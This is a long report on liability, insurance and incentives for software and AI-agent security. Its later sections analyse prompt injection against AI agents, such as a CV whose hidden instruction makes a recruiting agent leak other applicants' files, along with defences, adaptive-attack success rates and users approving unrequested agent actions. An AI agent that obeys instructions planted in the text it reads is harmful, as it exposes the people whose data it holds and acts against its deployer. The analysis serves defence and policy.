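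Insurance has a more basic limit. An insurer can cover house fires because few of its customers' houses burn down at once, but Anderson and Moore point out in *Information Security Economics* that one flaw in a widely used program can harm thousands of customers at the same time, as happened with MOVEit. Insurers are therefore reluctant to offer large amounts of cover, which limits their influence over security.

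### Why software vendors mostly escaped

The dental practices that bought the booking software probably accepted a licence in which the vendor promises very little and limits any compensation to the price paid. US courts have generally upheld such terms. In 1993, a bug in a Timberline Software program made a bid by the construction company Mortenson about $1.95 million too low. An internal Timberline memo had recorded the bug months earlier, but in 2000 the Washington Supreme Court enforced the licence, which limited Mortenson's compensation to the licence fee.

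Vendors have other ways to protect themselves. Anderson describes firms that offer, for a high fee, to send a technician to install each upgrade. Most customers install upgrades themselves to save money, and so lose much of their ability to sue if an upgrade destroys their files. Firms that write custom software get the client to sign every small change in the specification, which also makes it harder for the client to sue.

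The patients never signed the licence, so it doesn't bind them. But in many US states a person can't sue for negligence over a financial loss unless it came with an injury or property damage. The rule prevents one mistake from leading to endless claims, such as claims from every shop that lost trade when a factory closed. It also excludes much of the harm from stolen data, which is usually lost money, lost time and worry.

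A patient who gets past that rule still has to prove where the thief got the data. If someone takes out a loan in her name after breaches at four companies that held her details, each company can blame the other three. In one telephone survey for the Federal Trade Commission, 56% of identity-theft victims didn't know how the thief got their information.

Contract limits on liability don't protect vendors completely. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped millions of computers, and Delta Air Lines said it lost $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, a more serious form of carelessness that such limits often don't cover. If courts treat releasing a product with a known, exploited flaw as gross negligence,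 what the vendor knew will matter far more than it did in Mortenson's case.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes it much harder for software vendors to avoid paying, but only for some kinds of harm. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write its rules into national law. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. Free open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside any business.

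Someone harmed by a product has to prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A licence can't remove the right to compensation. A maker can be liable for a flaw that it could have fixed with an update, and it owes no less if an intruder also contributed to the harm.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Courts can also relax the burden of proof where the technology makes a claim excessively difficult to prove.

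Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. If an intruder steals and publishes the dental patients' records, the patients can claim only if the theft makes them ill. A family can claim if an intruder deletes its photographs through a flaw in a storage program. A practice that loses a week's income can't claim and has to rely on its contract.

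Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report flaws in their products that attackers are using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. These reports resemble the notices to state regulators that Kesari found more effective than letters to customers, although it is too early to know whether the requirement has changed what vendors do.

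Once the Act's security requirements take effect in December 2027, a product that breaks them may also be easier to prove defective in court under the directive. But the Act covers fewer AI agents than the directive, because it generally excludes software offered purely as an online service.

### Who answers for a hijacked agent

Suppose an employer's AI recruiting agent follows an instruction hidden in a CV and sends 500 other applicants' files to a stranger. The applicants will probably never find the attacker. They have no contract with the company that made the language model, and may not know which company it was. They can identify the employer, which chose the agent and gave it access to the mailbox.

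In Europe, data-protection law lets them claim compensation from the employer unless the employer proves it was in no way responsible. In the US, their position depends on the state, and they face the same obstacles as the dental patients. An employer can't easily avoid liability by blaming the software. In a small Canadian case in 2024, Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for its website chatbot's wrong advice to a passenger about refunds. The tribunal called the chatbot part of the airline's website and made the airline pay. Since January 2026, California law has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that somebody else was at fault.

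The employer can then try to recover the money from the model's vendor, but the standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 made this difficult. Both generally limited the vendor's liability to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months, so an employer that paid $20,000 a year and faced $1 million in claims would get back at most $20,000. Both also left the customer to judge whether the model's output suited its purpose. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. Both vendors agreed, however, to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringed copyright, which shows that they accept some risks when customers demand it and they can estimate the cost.

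The European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive of 2022 was meant to make claims over AI easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. People whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules on fault, and many would have to show what went wrong inside someone else's agent.

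Even the employer may not know whether an agent or a person acted. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 300 business leaders by the security company Arkose Labs, in which only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. It also cites a Cloud Security Alliance note, compiled from vendors' surveys, in which 68% of organisations couldn't reliably tell an agent's actions from a person's in their logs, and 31% had agents working under an employee's own identity. If that employee denies having sent the 500 files, the employer is in much the same position as a bank facing a disputed withdrawal.

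### Insurance for agents

Most insurers already cover some losses from agents without having decided to. A general liability or cyber policy written before companies used agents may not mention them, so a court might find that it covers the harm they cause. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the insured risk from agents is covered this way, and that insurers have not charged for it. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, so he benefits if insurers start to sell separate policies. His co-authors come from insurers, universities and AI companies.

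In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. In another, one in five companies reported a mature system for governing agents. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a company's controls can be adequate without being mature, and the two surveys asked about different companies.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses from Verisk, which writes policy wording for the industry, to exclude losses involving generative AI from general liability cover. Others sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's began offering a policy for companies that face legal claims because an AI tool performed badly. Trout and colleagues describe the early policies as inconsistent.

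If an insurer excludes AI agents from a policy, the company bears its own losses and may restrict its agents, but victims can go unpaid if the company goes bankrupt. A separate policy for agents can reward good practice with a lower price, but only if the insurer can tell which agents are safer. Insurers normally learn this from past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that agents change too fast for that, since the length of task they can complete alone doubles about every four months. They want insurers to test agents by attacking them before setting a price, much as insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

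Testing would not remove the risk of many claims at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a new way to hijack one model could affect a large share of an insurer's customers in the same week. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers may have to exclude losses caused by a failure at a model provider, which would leave companies uninsured for the event they could least afford. They propose government support for the most extreme cases.

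### The case against making vendors pay for everything

If vendors had to pay for all the harm their agents did, they would add the expected cost to their prices. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers who each pay $2,000 a year. The expected loss from a hijacked agent is $100 a year for 900 of them and $4,100 for the other 100, all hospitals and banks. The average is $500, so the vendor raises the price to $2,500. Low-risk customers now pay $500 for protection worth $100, and some leave. The average loss among those who remain is higher, so the price rises again. The vendor could charge each customer according to its risk, but it would have to know what each one lets its agent do. In August and Tunca's model, too, a vendor that pays for losses prefers to have fewer customers.

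Liability can also make companies secretive. Several British prosecutions over disputed withdrawals collapsed because banks refused to give defendants their security manuals. A vendor that has to pay for every flaw may discourage outside researchers from looking for flaws, or stop customers from connecting their own tools. But liability can also make a vendor search harder for flaws, as it does in Lam's model, where the vendor pays for damage. Liability is a harder problem for vendors of models that anyone can download, since they can't see or correct what people do with them.

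The most serious objection to making vendors liable is that deployers would take less care. Suppose an employer can require a person to approve every email its agent sends outside the company, at a cost of $10,000 a year. Approval cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 2% to 0.5%, which reduces the expected loss by $15,000. An employer that bears the whole loss will pay for approval. If the vendor has to cover 80% of the loss, the employer saves only $3,000 and stops requiring approval. The vendor can't easily replace that safeguard, because the employer decides what the agent can reach.

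The same thing happened with British banks, where the protected party was the one running the system. So the argument against full vendor liability applies equally to present contracts, under which a vendor that could make its model harder to hijack pays almost nothing if it doesn't.

The 2015 card rule avoided both mistakes by charging whichever side had not adopted the chip. A similar rule for agents might make the vendor pay if the agent exceeded limits the deployer had set, and the deployer pay if it had set none. Card networks could write their rule because everyone knew what a chip terminal was and each payment recorded whether the chip had been used. Agents have no agreed equivalent of the chip. A court applying such a rule today would also need a record of what the deployer had allowed and what the agent did, and most companies doubt they could produce one.

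## Experiments on developers and device owners

Liability, deadlines and default settings influence companies, but individual developers write unsafe commands and individual owners leave cameras infected. Researchers have run experiments on what gets these people to act, such as a client mentioning security or an internet provider cutting off their connection.

### Finding a flaw in someone else's code

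Many companies use code review, in which a second developer reads each change to a program before it goes live. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested how well it catches flaws. They asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years' professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing staff holidays, without telling them the study was about security.

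The researchers randomly gave each reviewer code with one of two flaws. One version inserted text typed by the user into a database command, as in the dental booking example. The other accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. For example, a request for minus five days' leave might add five days to someone's allowance. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

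| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Both flaws arise because the program trusts what a user types. Reviewers found the well-known one, SQL injection, far more often than the unchecked number. The warning led almost half of those who had missed the SQL injection to find it, so they had the knowledge but weren't using it. One reviewer explained that he had mainly been looking for good programming practice. The warning helped much less with the unchecked number, probably because reviewers lacked the knowledge to spot it.

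Braz and colleagues did not have a control group review the code again without a warning, so some reviewers might have found the flaw anyway. But the code also contained an ordinary bug, and nobody who missed it the first time found it on the second look, so rereading alone probably achieved little.

In 2024 CISA and the FBI asked vendors to check every code change for joined commands. Based on these figures, a reviewer who isn't thinking about security would miss about a third of them. Two such reviewers would miss about 12% if their mistakes were independent, and more if both tended to miss the same commands. Real reviewers may do better because they know their own program. They may also do worse, because the volunteers who finished the task were unusually willing. Fewer than a third of the 472 people who opened the study's web page completed it properly.

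### Storing passwords, with and without a request

A careful website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to calculate from the password but hard to turn back into it. The site also mixes in random data, called a salt, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. A thief who copies the database then has to guess each password separately.

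Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students a working day to build the registration page of a social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely, and told the others that the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use. Nobody in the second group stored them securely. The team later added 20 more students. Across all 40, 12 of the 20 students asked for security provided some, compared with none of the other 20.

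Of the 28 students whose storage was insecure, 15 said they would have done it properly for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers for a similar job. Leaving out one who guessed it was a study, 13 of the 21 who were asked for security stored the passwords securely in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who weren't asked. The researchers then asked 18 of those who had submitted insecure work to fix it, and 12 switched to hashing. The typical freelancer took about three hours to respond, compared with about three days for the original job.

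Any kind of hashing counted as "secure," which was a low standard. Five of the 13 used a single round of MD5, an outdated method that scored 1 out of 7 on the researchers' scale. Across the study, eight freelancers used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Asking for security therefore made developers try, but many didn't know how to do it well.

Freelancers were also less likely to accept a €100 fee when the job description asked for secure storage. With that request, 11 of 31 accepted, compared with 12 of 18 without it. One freelancer asked for another €20 to add hashing. A client who doesn't mention security gets more offers at the lower price, much as a vendor who leaves security out can sell for less to buyers who can't see the difference.

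Better tools helped only developers who were already trying to store passwords securely. Half the students used Spring, a programming framework with a ready-made function for storing passwords, and the other half had to write their own. Among the students who attempted security, all but one of the Spring users scored 6 out of 7, while the others scored from 2 to 6. But Spring users who weren't asked for security didn't use the function, because it was optional. The 2017 team looked for a framework that stored passwords safely unless the developer opted out, and found none.

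A vaguer prompt seems to do less than a direct request for security, since planning helps little if the plan leaves security out. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), developers told to write a specification before coding stored passwords only slightly more securely than the rest. Only 38% of all developers in the study used hashing.

*Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) describes a later trial with company developers. They stored passwords more securely than the students and freelancers had, but asking for secure storage still made a difference. In another trial, freelancers were told they were taking part in research, and their results didn't differ significantly from those of the freelancers who thought the job was real. An artificial setting therefore doesn't seem to explain the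 effect of asking.

The studies are better evidence that asking developers for secure storage helps than of how many companies store passwords badly. Each combination of request and fee had only about ten freelancers, so only large effects could show up. Each developer worked alone, without the colleagues, scanners and security staff that might catch the mistake in a company. The trials predate the widespread use of AI coding tools, which might now hash passwords even if the developer doesn't ask for it.

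The experiments also can't explain why real managers don't ask for security, because the researchers decided who received the request. Many of the developers whom Ryan and colleagues surveyed were interested in security but had no training in it, and a manager could use that interest with little effort by writing the requirement into each task.

### Emails to the owners of vulnerable systems

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, scanned the internet for three problems: industrial equipment that anyone could reach, firewalls that left IPv6 unguarded, and servers that attackers were using to amplify floods of traffic. They emailed a randomly chosen group of the people responsible and, for comparison, did not contact others.

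A detailed email straight to the contact listed for the network worked best. Two weeks later, three times as many contacts had fixed some of their industrial equipment as in the group that received no email. The emails had no measurable effect on the servers that multiply traffic. Even in the best case, no more than 18% of contacts fixed anything, and a second email to those who hadn't acted had no further effect.

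*Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) reports a similar trial with 35,832 warnings about vulnerable web applications. The warnings reached an owner 5.8% of the time. About 40% of the owners who read one fixed the flaw, so roughly 2% of the warnings led to a repair. After a month, 74.5% of the applications were still vulnerable.

Better delivery of warnings would help but wouldn't solve the problem. If about 40% of those who read the warning fixed the flaw, about 60% left it in place after learning of it. In the trial by Li and colleagues, at most 40% of the contacts who opened a web page with full instructions fixed the problem. Some of these people may have lacked the skill or authority to make the change, rather than decided to accept the risk.

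### Cutting customers off until they act

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 123 customers of a European internet provider to three groups. All of them had devices infected with Mirai, the botnet that spread through default passwords. The provider emailed one group and did nothing for another. It put the third in quarantine, where almost any website they tried to visit led to a page explaining the infection and how to remove it.

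| | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Email made no measurable difference. The cleanup rate was high even among customers who were not notified, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai. Quarantine cleaned up about seven more devices in every 40 than doing nothing. The sample is small, but the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. Many customers misunderstood the problem, and some ran anti-virus software on a computer to clean a different device.

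The same provider quarantined customers whose devices weren't infected but which attackers could use to flood others with traffic. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,688 such customers. The provider sent notices only one day a week and had limited room in quarantine, so which customers it quarantined, emailed or didn't contact was close to random. The problem went away for 87% of the customers it quarantined, 75% of those it only emailed and 53% of those it didn't contact. The last figure is probably too high, since almost 30% of the devices in that group appeared in only one scan and may have moved to another network without being fixed.

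The owners lose little when their devices attack someone else, but quarantine affected them directly, and most of them acted. The quarantine was lenient, since customers could end their first one by filling in a form saying what they had done. About two-thirds used the form, and 86% of those had fixed the problem. Customers who filled it in without fixing anything risked another quarantine, and after two quarantines in a month they could no longer use the form. Some owners still knowingly kept the flaw, and 16% of the notified customers said they didn't want to change how they used the device.

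Quarantine would be harder to apply to companies. This provider never quarantined its business customers, and a company that loses its connection may lose a day's trade. In the Mirai study, 58% of infected business customers were clean after 14 days without being notified, and their median infection lasted 198 hours, three times as long as in the untreated household group. Çetin and colleagues suggest this is because businesses switch their devices off less often. Providers also have little reason to pay for quarantine, because they have to pay staff and handle complaints while most of the benefit goes to the victims of attacks.

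### Approving an agent's actions

An approval prompt for an AI agent shares features with both the password request and the quarantine page. It concerns one specific action, and work stops until somebody answers. But that person can restart the work immediately by clicking "approve", and faces no penalty if the action is a mistake.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people use such prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in an imaginary day. Their instructions required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond them. Those seven included reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

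One group had to approve or deny every action. For a second group, an AI model approved some required actions and sent all other actions, including the seven unrequested ones, to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI model screens first | User's own rules |
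|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Participants were somewhat selective. In the first group, 94% of the required actions went ahead, compared with 40% of the unrequested ones. Some of the unrequested actions were reasonable to approve, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed. Excluding that call, the first group still approved 32% of unrequested actions. If an attacker could make five independent attempts, each with a 32% chance of approval, at least one would succeed 86% of the time.

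Setting rules in advance gave less protection because people mostly put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They may have approved so many because setting rules made them feel safer, but Yan didn't test that explanation. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. The difference between this group and the one with AI screening could be due to chance.

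Yan counted approvals but didn't measure whether people had read the requests. The first group spent about 8 seconds on each action. The group with AI screening spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, but the extra time didn't make them stricter. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so a company that asked its staff whether the prompts worked would probably be told that they did.

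Real employees may approve more than these participants did. The session lasted about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. In an office, an employee might see thousands of harmless prompts before a harmful one, like the clerk who opens macros from suppliers every week. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they watch an agent more or less closely depending partly on time and fatigue. But people might also approve less when their own bank account is at risk instead of an imaginary one.

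In Yan's study, a "never" rule blocked every action it covered without depending on anyone's attention, but participants chose it for only 16 of the 140 rules. Enforcing such a rule also requires software that can recognise what each tool does, whereas the study classified the actions by hand. When Yan tested a language model for this task, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. All the tools in that test had honest descriptions, but an attacker could write a misleading one.

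## Experiments on prompt injection: whether agents have a fix to adopt

If hidden text could never hijack an agent, companies would have much less need to ask their staff to approve its actions. Prepared statements let developers prevent SQL injection. Since the term "prompt injection" appeared in 2022, researchers have found ways to make these attacks on language models rarer and less harmful, but no way to end them.

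### Why a language model has no placeholder

Suppose a dental practice uses an AI agent to read its email, look up appointments and patients' records, and send replies. A message arrives with a hidden instruction to send the week's appointments to a stranger.

A prepared statement works because the database receives the command and the surname separately. A language model receives the practice's instructions and the patient's message as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". A developer can put a label around the patient's message, but the label is only more tokens, so it makes some predictions more likely without ruling any out.

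An agent also has to act on some of what outsiders write. A database can store a surname without interpreting it, but an agent that receives the email "please move my appointment to Thursday" has to interpret the request and carry it out. If it ignored every emailed request, it could not do this work, so the model has to judge which requests are legitimate, and it can judge wrongly.

Hardy could fix the Tymshare compiler by keeping the customer's authority apart from the company's. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it can't reliably keep the two apart. He therefore advises developers to make attacks less likely and to limit the damage from those that succeed. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. The dental agent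 could then see only Ms Novak's appointments while it reads her email.

### Marking, training and filtering

The easiest defence to adopt is to put symbols such as « » around outside text and tell the model to ignore any commands between them. Some developers also repeat the user's request at the end of the prompt, as *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking outside text made attacks harder. A deployer has little reason to leave out the marks, but the model can still follow a command inside them.

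Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source. With methods such as StruQ and SecAlign, they restructure the training examples so that the model learns to obey text in one part of the prompt and ignore commands in another, according to *AgentSys* (2026). OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes malicious instructions. In a test where users tried to override instructions from a developer or from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But training on more attacks doesn't always help, and in research that Zorz (2026) describes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, it left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

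Detection filters are separate programs, often small language models, that look for signs of an attack. Some inspect text before the agent reads it, and others inspect an action before the agent takes it. MELON, for example, compares what the agent is about to do with what it would do without the user's request. If the action is the same either way, the instruction probably did not come from the user. *CausalArmor* (2026) similarly looks for actions influenced more by outside text than by the user's request.

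Filters miss some attacks and also raise false alarms. Suppose the practice receives 50,000 emails a year, five of them attacks. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails would catch four or five attacks and raise about 500 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 110 would be a real attack, so the receptionist who checks them might well stop looking carefully. David C also warns against filters that search for known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

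All of these defences do far worse against attackers who adapt to them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites one study in which such attackers succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of eight defences, and another in which they succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve. A vendor's score on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Few attacks in 420 fixed cases succeeded against the filter PIGuard, the training method Meta SecAlign or MELON, but up to 50% succeeded once attackers adapted. That figure probably exaggerates the problem for larger models. It comes from only 40 cases, which the researchers drew from those where the agent was vulnerable.

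*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups in which models had secrets to protect, using more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. In the set-up that held, ordinary program code checked each reply before the user saw it, and no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks.

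An attacker can't persuade program code to ignore its rules, but the code can only check for what its author can specify. A program can easily detect a known password in a reply. It is much harder to write one that detects every email the dental agent shouldn't send, because the same list of appointments may be fine to send to a dentist and wrong to send to anyone else. The program would need data on who asked for the list and where the address came from.

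### Designs that limit what a hijacked model can do

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable safety. They ask instead which useful agents a company can build if it accepts limits. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm. They describe six designs:

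| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the deployer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, if every action on the list is safe | Any request that the list doesn't cover |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email | Changes of plan after reading |
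| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only something like yes or no | Change the answer for the attacker's own document | Tasks that don't split into separate documents |
| Dual model | The model with tools never sees outside text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Corrupt the text that the reading model returns | Tasks in which outside text has to supply new instructions |
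| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | Change the content of a planned action | Tasks that nobody can write out in advance |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion | Answers that depend on the user's exact wording |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list CV screening as a use for the map-reduce and dual-model designs. If a separate model reads each CV and returns only a score, an instruction hidden in one CV can unfairly raise that CV's score, but it can't make the agent forward the other applicants' files.

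CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known example of the "code, then execute" design. It combines a fixed plan with a record of where each piece of data came from.

1. A planning model reads only the manager's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address, fetches the X-ray and sends it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. To get the address, it passes the email to a reading model that has no tools.
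3. The software keeps track of where each value came from. The X-ray came from the practice's records, and the address came from an outsider's email.
4. Before sending anything, the software applies a fixed rule. The practice's rule might be that X-rays can go only to an address already on file.

If hidden text in the email tells the agent to send every patient's records, the agent doesn't send them, because the program contains no such step. If the text causes the reading model to return a stranger's address, the rule blocks the message. CaMeL's protection comes from software that doesn't rely on a model to judge whether an action is safe, so it works even though neither model is harder to fool.

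The rule would also stop the X-ray if Ms Novak really had changed her address. The manager would then have to approve the exception, and Yan's participants approved many actions they should have refused. Somebody also has to write the rules, and loose rules give little protection. The design doesn't help with a request such as "do whatever patients ask for in today's emails", because the planning model can't write the program without reading the emails. An attacker may still be able to change what a permitted email says. For example, a reading model that summarises a malicious message could write a summary that asks the dentist to ignore a security alert.

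Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think these limits make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, since outside text should rarely determine its actions. The limits are a bigger problem for an assistant that searches a computer's files, because the right command often depends on what the last one found. In a system that answers questions from a database, a fixed plan prevents the model from using the results to decide whether to search again.

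Later designs try to recover some of this lost function. *ROPE* (2026) checks whether the user supplied each sensitive value, such as an address or an amount of money, in the request. If the manager had typed Ms Novak's new address, the agent could use it. If the address appeared only in an email, the check would be stricter. *DRIFT* (2025) derives a plan and a set of limits from the user's request, enforces them at every step, and tries to remove malicious instructions from what the tools return. *LivePI* (2026) allows some actions, blocks others and sends the rest to a person. It might allow a command that lists files on the computer but not one that sends data outside.

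Such designs will probably hold up better than marking, training or filtering, because an attacker can't use persuasion to get past a fixed rule. But researchers had tested them much less thoroughly against determined attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) noted in June that nobody yet knew whether CaMeL and a similar system called Progent would withstand an attacker who knew their rules and adapted. The paper proposes a test with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks. The test also counts how often each system asks a person for approval, which matters because a system could score well by passing every difficult decision to a tired employee.

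### What vendors publish about their models

AI vendors now report how often attacks on their models succeed. The results below come from OpenAI and from two reports of Anthropic's figures, by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6 and by Digital Applied (2026) for Claude Fable 5. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems by attacking them.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
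| Claude Opus 4.6, without extra safeguards | Operating a graphical interface | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extra safeguards | Operating a graphical interface | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's automated attacks through outside text | 0.21% per query |
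| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% |

Models are quickly getting better at resisting prompt injection. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.21%, down from 3.77% before, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on Gray Swan's test. On the coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 2.09% and Fable 5 scored 0.41%. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost perfectly. In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task found a message board full of instructions to misbehave, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

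Progress is less even for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some settings.

The same model can be safe in one job and easy to hijack in another. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded more than one time in six. A deployer who read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model use a web browser. OpenAI's 0.21% and Gray Swan's 8.5% don't contradict each other, because the first is a rate per query and the second is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

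### Whether a low rate is low enough

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt on GPT-6 Astra had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, 19% in 100 and 88% in 1,000. Reaching a 50% chance would take about 330 attempts, up from 18 at the earlier rate of 3.77%. That is a large improvement, but sending 330 emails costs almost nothing.

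The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that this calculation overstates the danger to any one system. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. In the test, reaching that level took 200 attempts. Apparently, some situations resist repeated attacks longer than others. But an attacker can look for the weak ones. At a success rate of 0.21%, someone who sent one malicious email to each of 10,000 companies with similar agents would hijack about 21 of them, and might not care which.

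How well the rates predict real attacks depends on who is attacking. Most criminals are probably less skilled than an automated attacker OpenAI built, so they may succeed less often. A skilled group that studies one company's agent for weeks could succeed more often than the tested attacks did.

Deployers can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. David C recommends logging what the model reads and does, and looking for failed actions, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If the practice notices and blocks an attacker after 15 attempts instead of 100, the attacker's chance of success falls from 19% to 3%. This works less well against someone who buys access to the same model and refines the attack there, because the practice would see only the finished version.

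### What a deployer can choose

Limiting what the agent can reach may reduce the risk far more than choosing a model that is harder to hijack. Suppose the practice has 10,000 patients, each leaked record would cause $100 of harm, and attackers make 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.21% chance of success. If the agent can open every record, a hijacking causes up to $1 million of harm, and the expected loss is about $190,000 a year. A model ten times harder to hijack would reduce the expected loss to about $21,000. If the practice kept the original model but let the agent open only the record of the patient who sent the message, a hijacking would expose one record, and the expected loss would be about $19.

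The restriction would make the agent less useful. An agent that reads outsiders' messages could no longer search for another patient willing to swap appointments or list the people due for a check-up. An employee, or a separate agent that never reads outside text, would have to do those jobs. If the time the agent saves on such jobs is worth less than $190,000 a year, the restriction is the better choice, provided the practice counts its patients' losses as well as its own.

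A company that knowingly deploys an agent that reads strangers' emails is choosing how much risk to accept. No vendor sells a complete fix for prompt injection, and David C warns against products whose makers claim to "stop" it. But the company can reduce the risk by using a more resistant model, adding checks in ordinary code and giving up some of the agent's abilities.

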